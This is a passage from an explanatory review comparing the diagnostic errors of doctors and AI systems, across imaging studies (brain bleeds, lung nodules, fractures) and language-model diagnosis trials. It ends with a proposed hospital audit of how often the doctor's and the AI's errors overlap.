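| Khoruzhaya and colleagues (doctors saw the AI's results) | 1,101 | 45 | 12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pedrini and colleagues | 331 | 53 | 12 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Järlevi and colleagues (Aidoc and on-call radiologist) | 176 | 17 | 24 | 2.3 | 7 |

In both Geneva and Stockholm, doctors and AI shared about three times as many misses as chance predicts. Overlaps this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the misses were unrelated. The Stockholm figure may be too low, because when two radiologists and all three AI products called a scan normal, the researchers accepted that without checking.

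Small bleeds and thin layers of blood on the brain's surface were common among both the AI's misses and the doctors'. Both also missed old bleeds, which darken on CT until they resemble the surrounding brain. In Geneva, Aidoc missed six of eight chronic subdural bleeds, which are old collections of blood under the brain's outer membrane, and the trainees missed none. But in Moscow, two of the 12 bleeds that radiologists missed and AI caught were chronic subdural bleeds.

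Even the overall ranking of AI and doctors depended on the hospital. In Geneva, Aidoc missed more than four times as many bleeds as the trainees, but in Stockholm it missed fewer than the on-call radiologists.

On most of the scans that only the doctors got right, the AI had raised a false alarm. In Moscow, only the radiologists were right on 338 scans, or 9.9%, and only the AI was right on 16. The AI raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists four, none of them on the same scan. The causes of false alarms varied by product. In Stockholm, 85 of the 110 false marks made by one unnamed product lay on the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain, or on the large veins beside it. Seven of the 98 false marks made by the other unnamed product were in those places.

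*AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared an AI with routine radiology reports on scans of patients who had just had a clot removed from a brain artery. The AI missed eight of 197 bleeds, while the reports missed 16. However, the AI raised 46 false alarms and the reports raised 11. Most of the AI's false alarms occurred where dark, damaged brain lay beside tissue that looked bright by comparison. As with the 148 chest X-rays, the choice of reader depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm.

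### Nodules in the lungs

*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) compared two radiologists with two commercial AI products on the chest CT scans of 102 patients at a Japanese hospital. The scans contained 353 nodules, which are small round growths that may be cancer. The radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3% of the nodules, and marked 1.6 and 3.6 false nodules per scan. The AI products found 89.2% and 80.2%, and marked 5.3 and 8.0 false nodules per scan.

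The researchers calculated how each feature changed the odds of detection. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature makes nodules harder to find. AI 1's odds ratio for nodules in the central part of the lung was 0.35. If it finds 92% of nodules in the outer lung, the odds there are 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. Multiplying by 0.35 gives odds of about 4, so it would find about 80% of similar nodules near the centre.

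| Feature | Reader A | Reader B | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy "ground-glass" nodule, not solid | 0.21 (0.07–0.61) | – | 0.53 (0.20–1.40) | – |
| Central location | 0.40 (0.18–0.87) | 0.45 (0.18–1.13) | 0.35 (0.18–0.71) | – |
| Next to a blood vessel | 0.30 (0.11–0.80) | 0.41 (0.12–1.37) | – | – |
| Over 8 mm, compared with under 6 mm | 5.72 (2.17–15.08) | 2.67 (0.95–7.53) | – | – |
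| 30 mm or larger | – | – | – | 0.24 (0.09–0.64) |
| Ten or more nodules in the patient | 1.18 (0.47–2.96) | – | – | 0.54 (0.31–0.95) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and a dash means that the final analysis for that reader or product did not include the feature. Each ratio compares nodules with other nodules for the same reader, not the reader with the AI, so triage decisions require comparing the ratios across the whole row. Central location lowered the odds by a similar amount for both radiologists and AI 1, so a hospital using AI 1 would gain little by sending radiologists the scans with central nodules.

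Very large masses are a better candidate for a rule. The published ratios imply that AI 2 missed nine of the 20 masses of 30 mm or more, and reader B found all 20. The researchers think that AI 2 was trained mainly on small, isolated nodules and mistook the masses for normal organs or other disease. AI 1 showed no such weakness, so a rule about large masses would apply only to AI 2.

The result for patients with many nodules is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The 138 nodules in this category came from only six patients, and the analysis treated each nodule as a separate case. One unusual patient could have produced much of the effect.

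The radiologists also differed from each other. Reader A was much worse at finding hazy nodules and those next to blood vessels or clouded lung. None of these features reliably predicted reader B's misses, even though reader B had less experience (five years against 19). Reader B also marked more than twice as many false nodules, so part of the difference may be that reader B was more willing to mark anything doubtful.

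The scans probably put the AI at a disadvantage, because the hospital's CT slices were 5 mm thick and developers usually train such products on slices of about 1 mm, which show small nodules more sharply. Watanabe and colleagues note that AI 1 had done well on thin slices in an earlier Japanese study. The reference standard also excluded solid nodules under 3 mm, so the study counted a false alarm when AI 2 correctly marked a 2 mm nodule.

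### Fractures in children with brittle bones

Children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition, break bones easily, and repeated healing changes the shape of their bones. Developers' training images include few such children. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* covers 336 X-ray images of 48 of them, with 206 fractures. The AI classified 74.8% of the examinations correctly, compared with an average of 83.4% for seven radiologists. Its sensitivity was 86% and its specificity 57%, compared with 94% and 85% in a different group of 478 children.

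In the 76 disagreements in which at least five of the seven radiologists were right, the AI missed 52 fractures and raised 24 false alarms. In the ten in which the AI was right, the radiologists had usually seen a fracture that wasn't there. The average radiologist had a much smaller lead over the AI than the group did, judging 85% of images correctly compared with the AI's 82%. The AI missed 80 fractures. For 28 of them, at least three of the seven radiologists missed the fracture too.

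The radiologists read the images again at least eight weeks later, this time with the AI's marks. Their accuracy per examination rose to 90.7%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. But the average radiologist also withdrew 35 fracture marks where the AI had marked nothing, and 16 of those were real fractures, which both the radiologist and the AI then missed. Overall, the average radiologist missed 47 fractures, up from 41. Because no group read the images twice without the AI, practice may explain part of these changes.

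### Which features could guide triage

A lesion's size, texture and position are known only after a reader has found it. If AI 2 misses a 40 mm mass, the hospital won't know the mass is there until a radiologist looks at the scan. To use "large mass" as a rule, the hospital would need a second program to detect large masses or a radiologist to check every scan for them.

Hospitals know a patient's diagnosis and medical history before the scan, so unusual patient groups are the most practical place to look for predictable differences between doctors and the AI. The evidence is mixed. Specialist radiologists clearly did better than the AI on children with brittle bones. Doctors and the AI did equally well on patients who had had breast-conserving surgery, and the AI missed fewer bleeds than doctors did in patients who had had a clot removed. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors do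 better on unusual patients, and would have to measure each group separately.

The number of lesions had opposite effects in two of the studies. In Geneva, Aidoc did best on patients with several types of bleed, catching 97.7% of these cases, because one correct mark was enough to flag the scan. AI 2 did worse on patients with many lung nodules, because the researchers counted every nodule separately. Multiple lesions can therefore make the AI's task easier if the hospital only needs an alert, but harder if it needs a full count.

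None of these research groups found a feature in one set of scans and then tested whether it predicted who would be right on new ones. Lehnen and colleagues came closest to a usable rule. After seeing which cancers the AI had missed, they worked out what would have happened if it had ignored its weaker calcification findings and flagged lumps that looked slightly less suspicious. It would have found 107 cancers instead of 102 and sent 1,759 women to the radiologists' discussion instead of 1,223, or about 107 more women for each extra cancer. Because they designed the rule around the cancers it was meant to catch, it would probably do worse on new patients.

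A more general approach is to predict the AI's errors without specifying which features of a scan cause them. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor made of several models that runs alongside a commercial program for detecting brain bleeds. The monitor rates how much to trust each of the program's answers, without access to its internal workings. On 2,919 scans, it sorted the answers by confidence well enough to improve overall performance.

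Such a monitor estimates only the AI's error on each scan, but the difference between the AI and the doctors also depends on the doctors' error, which varies too. In Stockholm, the on-call radiologists missed 11% of the bleeds that Aidoc caught and 41% of those that it missed. Even a monitor that flagged all 17 bleeds that Aidoc missed would have sent them to radiologists who had overlooked seven of them.

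## Language models and doctors diagnosing the same patients

Doctors usually read a mammogram or a head scan to answer one question, such as whether there is a cancer or a bleed. A doctor seeing a new patient has to choose among thousands of diseases. Language models can attempt this too, by reading a written account of the patient and listing the most likely diagnoses. The list may rank the correct disease third, or include only a closely related one, so researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they can compare the model's errors with the doctors'.

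### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's model o1 with two experienced hospital physicians on 76 emergency patients in Boston. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers picked patients at random from those the emergency department admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care over two weeks. They copied the text of each patient's medical record at three moments: after the nurse's first assessment, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission.

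At each moment, o1 and the two physicians listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians read the whole record, including later visits, to settle the final diagnosis, then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. A list counted as correct if it included the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Text available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
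| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to the ward | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments but not on admission, when o1 was ahead of the better physician by two patients.

The scorers could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model, so bias towards either side is unlikely. But before they discussed their differences, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. With 76 patients, a few borderline scores could noticeably change how often the doctor seems to do better than the model.

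The two physicians never met the patients and gave second opinions from the same text that o1 received. At the second and third moments, that text included notes from the doctors who had examined the patient, and the admission notes contained those doctors' own assessment and plan. Part of o1's 82% is therefore due to those doctors' work. The study doesn't show how o1 compares with them.

A newer model can do better overall and still do worse on some cases. Brodeur and colleagues found that, of 70 published teaching cases, a preview version of o1 did better than the older GPT-4 on 17, equally well on 48 and worse on 5. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and hospitals can now use much stronger models.

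### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

In October 2026, *Science* published a test of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. According to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, it first decides what to ask the patient, then chooses tests and revises its ideas as results arrive. Microsoft introduced this step-by-step format in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters where the doctor or the AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.

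MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases, while generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases from a hospital database, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The doctors could consult reference materials.

Allowing reference materials answered a criticism of the 2025 version, in which 21 physicians scored 20% and the AI 85.5%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that those physicians had restricted access to textbooks and other resources that doctors normally use. We can't tell how much of the physicians' rise from 20% to 36% came from the reference materials, since other parts of the study may have changed too. Either way, 36% is a poor guide to how often a hospital would get such cases right, because specialists or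 teams usually handle them and neither took part in the comparison (UA.News, *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*).

The orchestrator accounts for little of the lead. UA.News reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and that the orchestrator added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly change accuracy or cost. It helped weaker models far more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

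### What two averages leave open

None of these percentages show how often a doctor was right on a patient whom the AI got wrong. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right and *h* the share the doctor gets right. The share that only the doctor gets right, *d*, must satisfy

max(0, *h* − *a*) ≤ *d* ≤ min(*h*, 1 − *a*)

The share of cases that only the doctor gets right, *d*, cannot exceed the AI's error rate, 1 − *a*, because the AI is wrong in all of those cases. The lower limit on *d* is above zero only if the doctor is right more often than the AI. If their errors are unrelated, *d* is *h* × (1 − *a*), where *h* is the doctor's accuracy and *a* is the AI's.

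After the nurse's assessment, o1 diagnosed 67% of the 76 patients correctly and physician 1 diagnosed 55%. The same averages could result from different overlaps. At one extreme, o1 could have been right on all 42 patients whom the physician diagnosed correctly and on nine more, so the physician would have added nothing. At the other, the physician could have been right on all 25 patients whom o1 got wrong, with o1 alone right on 34, so at least one of them would have been right on every patient.

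| Comparison | AI right | Doctor right | Only the doctor right: possible range | Only the doctor right: if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and physician 1, nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 0–32.9% | 18.2% |
| o1 and physician 2, nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 50.0% | 0–32.9% | 16.4% |
| o1 and physician 1, admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 0–18.4% | 14.5% |
| MAI-DxO and generalists, journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 0–16.8% | 6.1% |
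| MAI-DxO and generalists, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 0–19.7% | 9.2% |

A more accurate AI lowers the upper limit on the share of cases that favour the doctors, whatever the doctors do. But the share also depends on how many doctors take part. Suppose a case counts as favouring the doctors whenever o1 is wrong and at least one of the two physicians is right. With unrelated errors, the share after the nurse's assessment then rises from 18% to about 26%, although neither physician has become more accurate.

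Brodeur and colleagues' article gives totals for the doctors and the AI but does not show which of them was right on each patient. Other studies often leave this out too. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals audit how the two sides' results overlap case by case. They know of no published breakdown of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

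### How often doctors knew what the models missed

The fullest case-by-case comparison is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 2,133 vignettes, or short written case descriptions, from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, about 19 per case. About 59% of these physicians were still in specialist training, and most of the others were senior doctors. The researchers gave the same text to five models that are now old: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large.

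The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. Individual physicians left it out in 49% of all cases. These ranges imply roughly the following for the models with the fewest and the most misses, each paired with one physician at a time.

| Who listed the correct diagnosis | Model with fewest misses | Model with most misses |
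|---|---|---|
| Both | 41% | 31% |
| Only the model | 25% | 15% |
| Only the physician | 10% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 34% |

Zöller and colleagues call the errors complementary, and in 10% to 20% of all cases the model missed the diagnosis and a physician got it right. But doctors and AI tended to fail on the same cases, as they did with brain bleeds and retinal photographs. For the model with the fewest misses, only the physician was right in 10% of cases, and neither was right in 24%. If the errors had been unrelated, both figures would have been 17%.

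The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians. The models always gave five diagnoses, while a physician could give just one and so had fewer chances to include the correct disease. Software also matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so a physician who wrote a more general name for the right disease may have received no credit.

The share also changes if several doctors work on each case. When the researchers pooled the answers of five physicians, the group missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases. The model with the fewest misses did better than a single physician on these cases but worse than the group. In about 19% of cases only the group was right, and in 7% only the model was.

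### Combining the answers

To combine several lists, Zöller and colleagues gave each diagnosis 1 point divided by its rank, so first place earned 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. They multiplied these points by a weight for the doctor or model that wrote the list, then added up each diagnosis's points across the lists.

Suppose the correct diagnosis is pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. A doctor lists pericarditis first and pneumonia second. A model lists heart attack first, pericarditis second and a blood clot in the lung third. If the doctor and the model count equally, and a diagnosis gets 1 point for first place and half a point for second, pericarditis gets 1.5 points and heart attack gets 1, so the combined list puts the right disease first. If a second model with the same list as the first replaces the doctor, heart attack gets 2 points and pericarditis gets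 1, so the combined list wrongly puts heart attack first.

The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest. Every participant started with a weight of 1, which increased when they were right and others were wrong. In a group of four, the only participant to get a case right gained 0.75, and nobody gained anything if all four were right. All the physicians shared one weight because most had answered too few cases for an individual estimate.

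One doctor and one model together did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor, and even the weakest model, which was worse than the average doctor, usually helped a little. Adding doctors improved the best model's results the least. Newer models are much more accurate than all five, so adding doctors would probably improve their results even less.

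Mixed groups did best because models and doctors tended to make different mistakes. Two models agreed on their first choice more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. A second model therefore often repeats the first one's mistake, as in the heart attack example, while a doctor who is wrong usually names a different disease. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can vary widely, while right answers all name the same disorder.

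Agreement between a doctor and a model is more informative for an open diagnosis than for a yes-or-no reading of a scan. Two readers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree, whereas a doctor and a model that are both wrong on an open question usually name different diseases. Their disagreement signals that the case needs more attention, so a hospital could use it as a triage score. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second doctor only if the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

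Unlike deferral in the imaging studies, the suggestion requires a doctor to diagnose every patient first, so it reduces the need only for second opinions. Combining the lists of diagnoses doesn't require predicting which cases the doctor would diagnose better than the model, and Zöller and colleagues did not try to predict this.

The method also depends on the doctor answering before seeing the model's list. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise argues for combining independent judgements instead of showing doctors the AI's advice. Doctors who see a language model's answer become more accurate overall but sometimes rely on it wrongly (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026).

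### The same comparison with newer models

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Polish physicians with four recent language models and with Doctorina, a medical assistant built on language models. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina. The 150 patients were invented, and the doctors and AIs questioned a simulated patient before naming each diagnosis.

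The first-choice diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases for Doctorina, 78.7% for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The physicians' first choice matched in 57.0% of cases, and none of the eight physicians did better than Doctorina on the cases they handled.

All five AI systems were wrong on eight cases, and on seven of these every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If the physicians' errors had been unrelated to the AI systems' errors, we would expect every physician to be wrong on only about two of the eight. Some of the seven may be bad test cases, with too little information or a doubtful reference answer, since no AI system or physician reached that answer.

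Doctorina was wrong on 27 of the 150 cases (18%). No physician was right on seven of those, so physicians could have been right where Doctorina was wrong on at most 20 cases, or 13%. At least one other language model was right on 19 of the 27. For a hospital using Doctorina, a second model might catch about as many errors as a physician would, though the hospital would first have to know which model to believe.

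The models also shared many errors with one another. The published counts imply the following overlaps with Doctorina's 27 errors.

| Compared with Doctorina's first run | Errors by the other system | Shared errors | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 16 | 7.0 |
| Doctorina, run again | 29 | 17 | 5.2 |

The last row matters most for deciding who should handle a case. When Doctorina ran again on the same patients, it corrected 10 of its 27 errors but got 12 cases wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes came from runs that produced no valid answer, but even among the 143 cases with valid answers both times, 17 changed. Researchers can therefore estimate a language model's probability of error on a case by running it repeatedly, without the simulated cut-offs that Raghu and colleagues needed for their image-reading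 network. If Doctorina gets a case wrong half the time and a physician gets it wrong 30% of the time, the physician is the better choice, but a study that ran Doctorina once would have an even chance of counting the case in Doctorina's favour.

### What a written case leaves out

In all of these comparisons, doctors worked without most of the information they use at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues point out that clinicians also rely on sounds and images, such as how distressed a patient seems. Two patients with stomach pain might have identical notes even though one shifts comfortably in bed and the other lies rigid because any movement hurts. A doctor in the room would worry much more about the second, but a model or a physician in the Boston study, reading only the notes, would treat them alike.

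This could hide cases that favour doctors. Researchers could look for such hidden knowledge with the swap test that Alur and colleagues used on patients with bleeding in the gut, but pair patients to whom a language model gives the same risk after reading the entire record.

Testing a model on written records may also overstate its ability, because clinicians have already decided which symptoms to ask about and record, and which tests to order. Vignettes are selected and checked further. An editorial board confirmed that each case in the Human Diagnosis Project contained enough information to support its diagnosis, which isn't guaranteed with real patients, and Zöller and colleagues excluded every case with images. The editors may also have passed over very rare and very ordinary cases, so the researchers expect smaller gains in a clinic than they measured.

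Step-by-step tests make the AI do part of a doctor's work by having it ask for information, and this can change whether the AI or the doctor does better. Nkansah and colleagues cite earlier research in which general-purpose models did worse than physicians on cases drawn from real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather the information in stages. Newer systems beat physicians in simulated consultations, so the earlier result is probably a poor guide to current models. But simulated consultations are simpler than real ones. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's study, another AI agent looked up the answers in existing records. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them, and a doctor who notices a hesitation can ask again.

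Microsoft plans to test its system at the hospital where Brodeur and colleagues worked. According to UA.News, patients who agree will use it alongside their normal care, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This will be the first study in this group to compare AI with doctors who have seen the patients. If the researchers publish results for each patient, readers will be able to count the cases that only the doctors got right.

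Emergency doctors mainly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient, so a correct diagnosis is only part of their job. Reviewers in the Polish study rated the proposed tests and treatment separately from the diagnosis. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right disease but its tests or treatment were rated below "good". In 14 others, it named the wrong disease but both were rated good or better. The cases where doctors do better on diagnosis could therefore be quite different from those where they do better on treatment.

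### Which patients still favour doctors

Recent evidence suggests that AI's advantage over doctors is larger on difficult cases. In the Polish study, Doctorina was right on 83.5% of the simplest cases and 80.0% of the most complex ones, while the physicians' accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.7%. Only 15 cases were in the most complex group, so the wider gap could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that complexity helped the doctors.

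Doctors don't clearly do better than language models on rare diseases either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians gained most from AI help on the rarest diseases, where they had been least accurate without it, although they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. An image-reading network tends to miss diseases that had few examples in its training data, but a language model's training text may cover thousands of rare diseases that a given doctor has never seen.

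The doctor's speciality matters more. Nkansah and colleagues cite a review of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but the AI did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and many of the models tested are now out of date. Neither *Science* study tested specialists on cases from their own field, so the recent results don't show whether a cardiologist would still beat the best models on heart patients. A hospital could easily base a deferral rule on speciality, since it often knows which speciality a case belongs to before it knows the diagnosis.

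Brodeur and colleagues also checked whether the preview version of o1 listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss because a delay could be fatal. On 18 teaching cases, it typically included 92% of them, not significantly more than senior physicians or trainees did. The sample is too small to show that the doctors were as good as the model. Still, the model's large lead in average accuracy doesn't establish that it misses fewer of these diagnoses.

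In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), doctors also consistently flagged medical notes with subtle inconsistencies that models often overlooked. One note recommended a treatment that conflicted with earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. OpenAI's o1-mini missed the conflict, but GPT-4.1 caught it after the researchers included relevant examples in its prompt, so doctors no longer had an advantage on that note.

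The Boston results give no support for reserving doctors for patients whose records still contain very little, since both physicians came closest to o1 when the record was fullest. The model led physician 1 by 12 percentage points after the nurse's assessment, 11 after the emergency doctor's examination and 3 on admission. It led physician 2 by 17, 20 and 12 points at the same stages.

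## Checking whether the pattern holds: a proposed hospital audit

A hospital that plans to use a language model could measure how often its doctors are right and the model is wrong. In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed a way to do this, and said they knew of no hospital that had published such figures. They want hospitals to do the audit before clinicians start using the model, and to judge the model by both its accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the clinicians'.

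### Sorting the cases four ways

For each case, a clinician who can't see the model's output records a diagnosis and a plan. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, then scores both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case is then a shared success, a clinician-only error, a model-only error or a shared error. The model might have prevented the clinician-only errors, and clinicians who followed its advice might have repeated the model-only errors. The double-fault rate is the share of all cases in which both are wrong.

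Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with an invented hospital that checks 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician was right and the model wrong in 60 cases. Both were wrong in 15 cases, a double-fault rate of 1.5%. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the rate would be 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, which is about seven cases. The hospital found 2.1 times as many. The correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.10, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so even a weak correlation can double the number of cases that both get wrong.

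A fixed language model can give different answers to the same case, as Doctorina did, so a hospital would do better to run it several times on each case.

### Programs that failed together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran one million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of the same program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Software engineers had hoped to make programs safer by taking a vote among such versions, which would hide most failures if the versions failed on different inputs. Amoei and colleagues cite Knight and Leveson's result as a warning to hospitals that expect a doctor and an AI to fail separately.

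The clinician and the model can fail on the same cases just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 cases are hard. The clinician errs on 40 of these and the model on 32, while on the other 900 the clinician errs on 55 and the model on 43. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they would share about 13 errors on the hard cases and 2 or 3 on the rest, which gives the 15 in the example. That is about twice as many shared errors as we would expect from their totals alone, and it could happen even if the clinician failed from tiredness and the model from a gap in its training data.

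In this example, the model makes eight fewer errors than the clinician on the hard cases, so a hospital that sent all of them to the clinician would do worse than one that left them to the model.

### What 1,000 cases can establish

The hospital wants to know the rate of shared errors among all its patients, and the 15 in the sample give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. If the true rate were 0.9%, an audit of 1,000 cases would find about nine shared errors, give or take six. If it were 2.5%, the audit would find about 25, give or take ten. A count of 15 is just within both ranges, so we can't rule out either rate.

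Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from unrelated errors. Here the limit is 0.855%, and the whole interval lies above it, so the hospital would reject the model. If the interval included the limit, the audit would be too small to decide, and the hospital would need to check more cases or restrict where it uses the model. In this example, the result would have been inconclusive if only one side had made one of the 15 shared errors.

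Even a clinician and a model whose errors are unrelated would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits, if passing requires the whole interval to lie below 0.855%. With 1,000 cases, they could share at most two errors and still pass, but they would share seven on average. The hospital would reject the pair in fewer than 1% of these audits and get an inconclusive result in about 96%. With 20,000 cases, they could share up to 145 errors and would share 142 or 143 on average. The hospital would need about 41,000 cases to give such a pair a 90% chance of passing.

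Audits of this size are expensive because doctors have to settle the correct answer for each case. At ten minutes a case, 20,000 cases would take one doctor nearly two years of full-time work. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for cases in which an error could cause serious harm. If such cases make up 1% of patients, a 1,000-case audit contains about ten, far too few to estimate how often the doctor and the AI both get them wrong.

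A looser limit would make the audit practical. If the hospital accepted any rate of shared errors below twice the expected rate, a pair with unrelated errors would pass about 87% of 2,000-case audits. A pair that shared 1.5 times as many errors as expected would also pass about a quarter of the time, so the hospital would have to decide whether it could tolerate that much overlap.

A model that fails the test could probably still help the hospital. Suppose the hospital in the example follows the researchers' advice and sends every disagreement to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer. In 140 cases, exactly one side is wrong. Even if the second clinician got a third of these wrong, about 47 errors would remain, plus at most 15 shared ones. The total of about 62 would be lower than the clinician's 95 or the model's 75. In most earlier comparisons, the overlap between doctors' and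 AI errors was well above 1.2 times the expected level, including about three times for brain bleeds in Geneva and Stockholm, so a hospital that insisted on unrelated errors might reject nearly every useful model.

### Small studies that find a group favouring doctors

The same arithmetic applies to studies that compare doctors with a model and then report a type of case on which the doctors do better. Suppose such a study has 500 cases with the error rates in the example, and the researchers divide them into ten groups of 50 by features unrelated to who is right. The model is better overall, but the doctors have a 28% chance of making fewer errors than the model in any one group and a 96% chance of doing so in at least one of the ten. The chance that they lead by at least four cases, or eight percentage points, in some group is one in three.

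Confirming a real advantage takes many more cases. Suppose the model errs on 12% of blurred images, the doctor on 8%, and both on 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 780 blurred images. If one image in ten is blurred, they would have to collect 7,800 images. Most of the studies that described which scans AI gets wrong had far fewer cases of each type. Their findings are worth testing on new patients, but a hospital shouldn't change who reads its scans because of them.

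### When the model changes

The best estimate of how much a new model version matters comes from fact-checking. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw the probability OpenAI's GPT-4o gave that each statement was true. They were right more often than GPT-4o when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and less often when it was more certain. The best policy therefore sent people the uncertain statements, which made up 45.5% of the total.

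In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers recalculated the policy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The share of statements best sent to people fell to 13.9%. Sending those to people improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, down from 2.3 points with GPT-4o. The calculation reused the human accuracy measured in 2024, so the range in which people beat the AI stayed the same. The share fell because the newer model was rarely uncertain.

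The share best sent to people can depend on how a hospital obtains the model's confidence. The 45.5% figure came from the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to state a probability, the share fell to 33.2%.

As models improve, mistakes in the reference standard also account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and on 12 of them the database was wrong or the answer was ambiguous. Medical reference standards have similar problems, so when a model is very accurate, it may have been right in some of the few remaining cases where doctors seem to beat it.

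Amoei and colleagues use the term complementarity drift for the possibility that a model becomes more accurate but less useful as a check on clinicians. Suppose an update to the model in the example cuts its errors from 75 to 50 but raises the number it shares with the clinician from 15 to 25. If the hospital resolves every disagreement correctly, only the shared errors remain, so the updated model leaves ten more. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would welcome the update. Even retraining the same retinal network shifted where its first errors appeared in the ranking.

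### When the hospital or the scanner changes

The evidence on new sites and equipment comes from breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in England's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers that appeared over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's cut-off. If the hospitals had relied on the earlier results, they would have started with the wrong cut-off, and radiologists would have outperformed the AI on a different set of cases.

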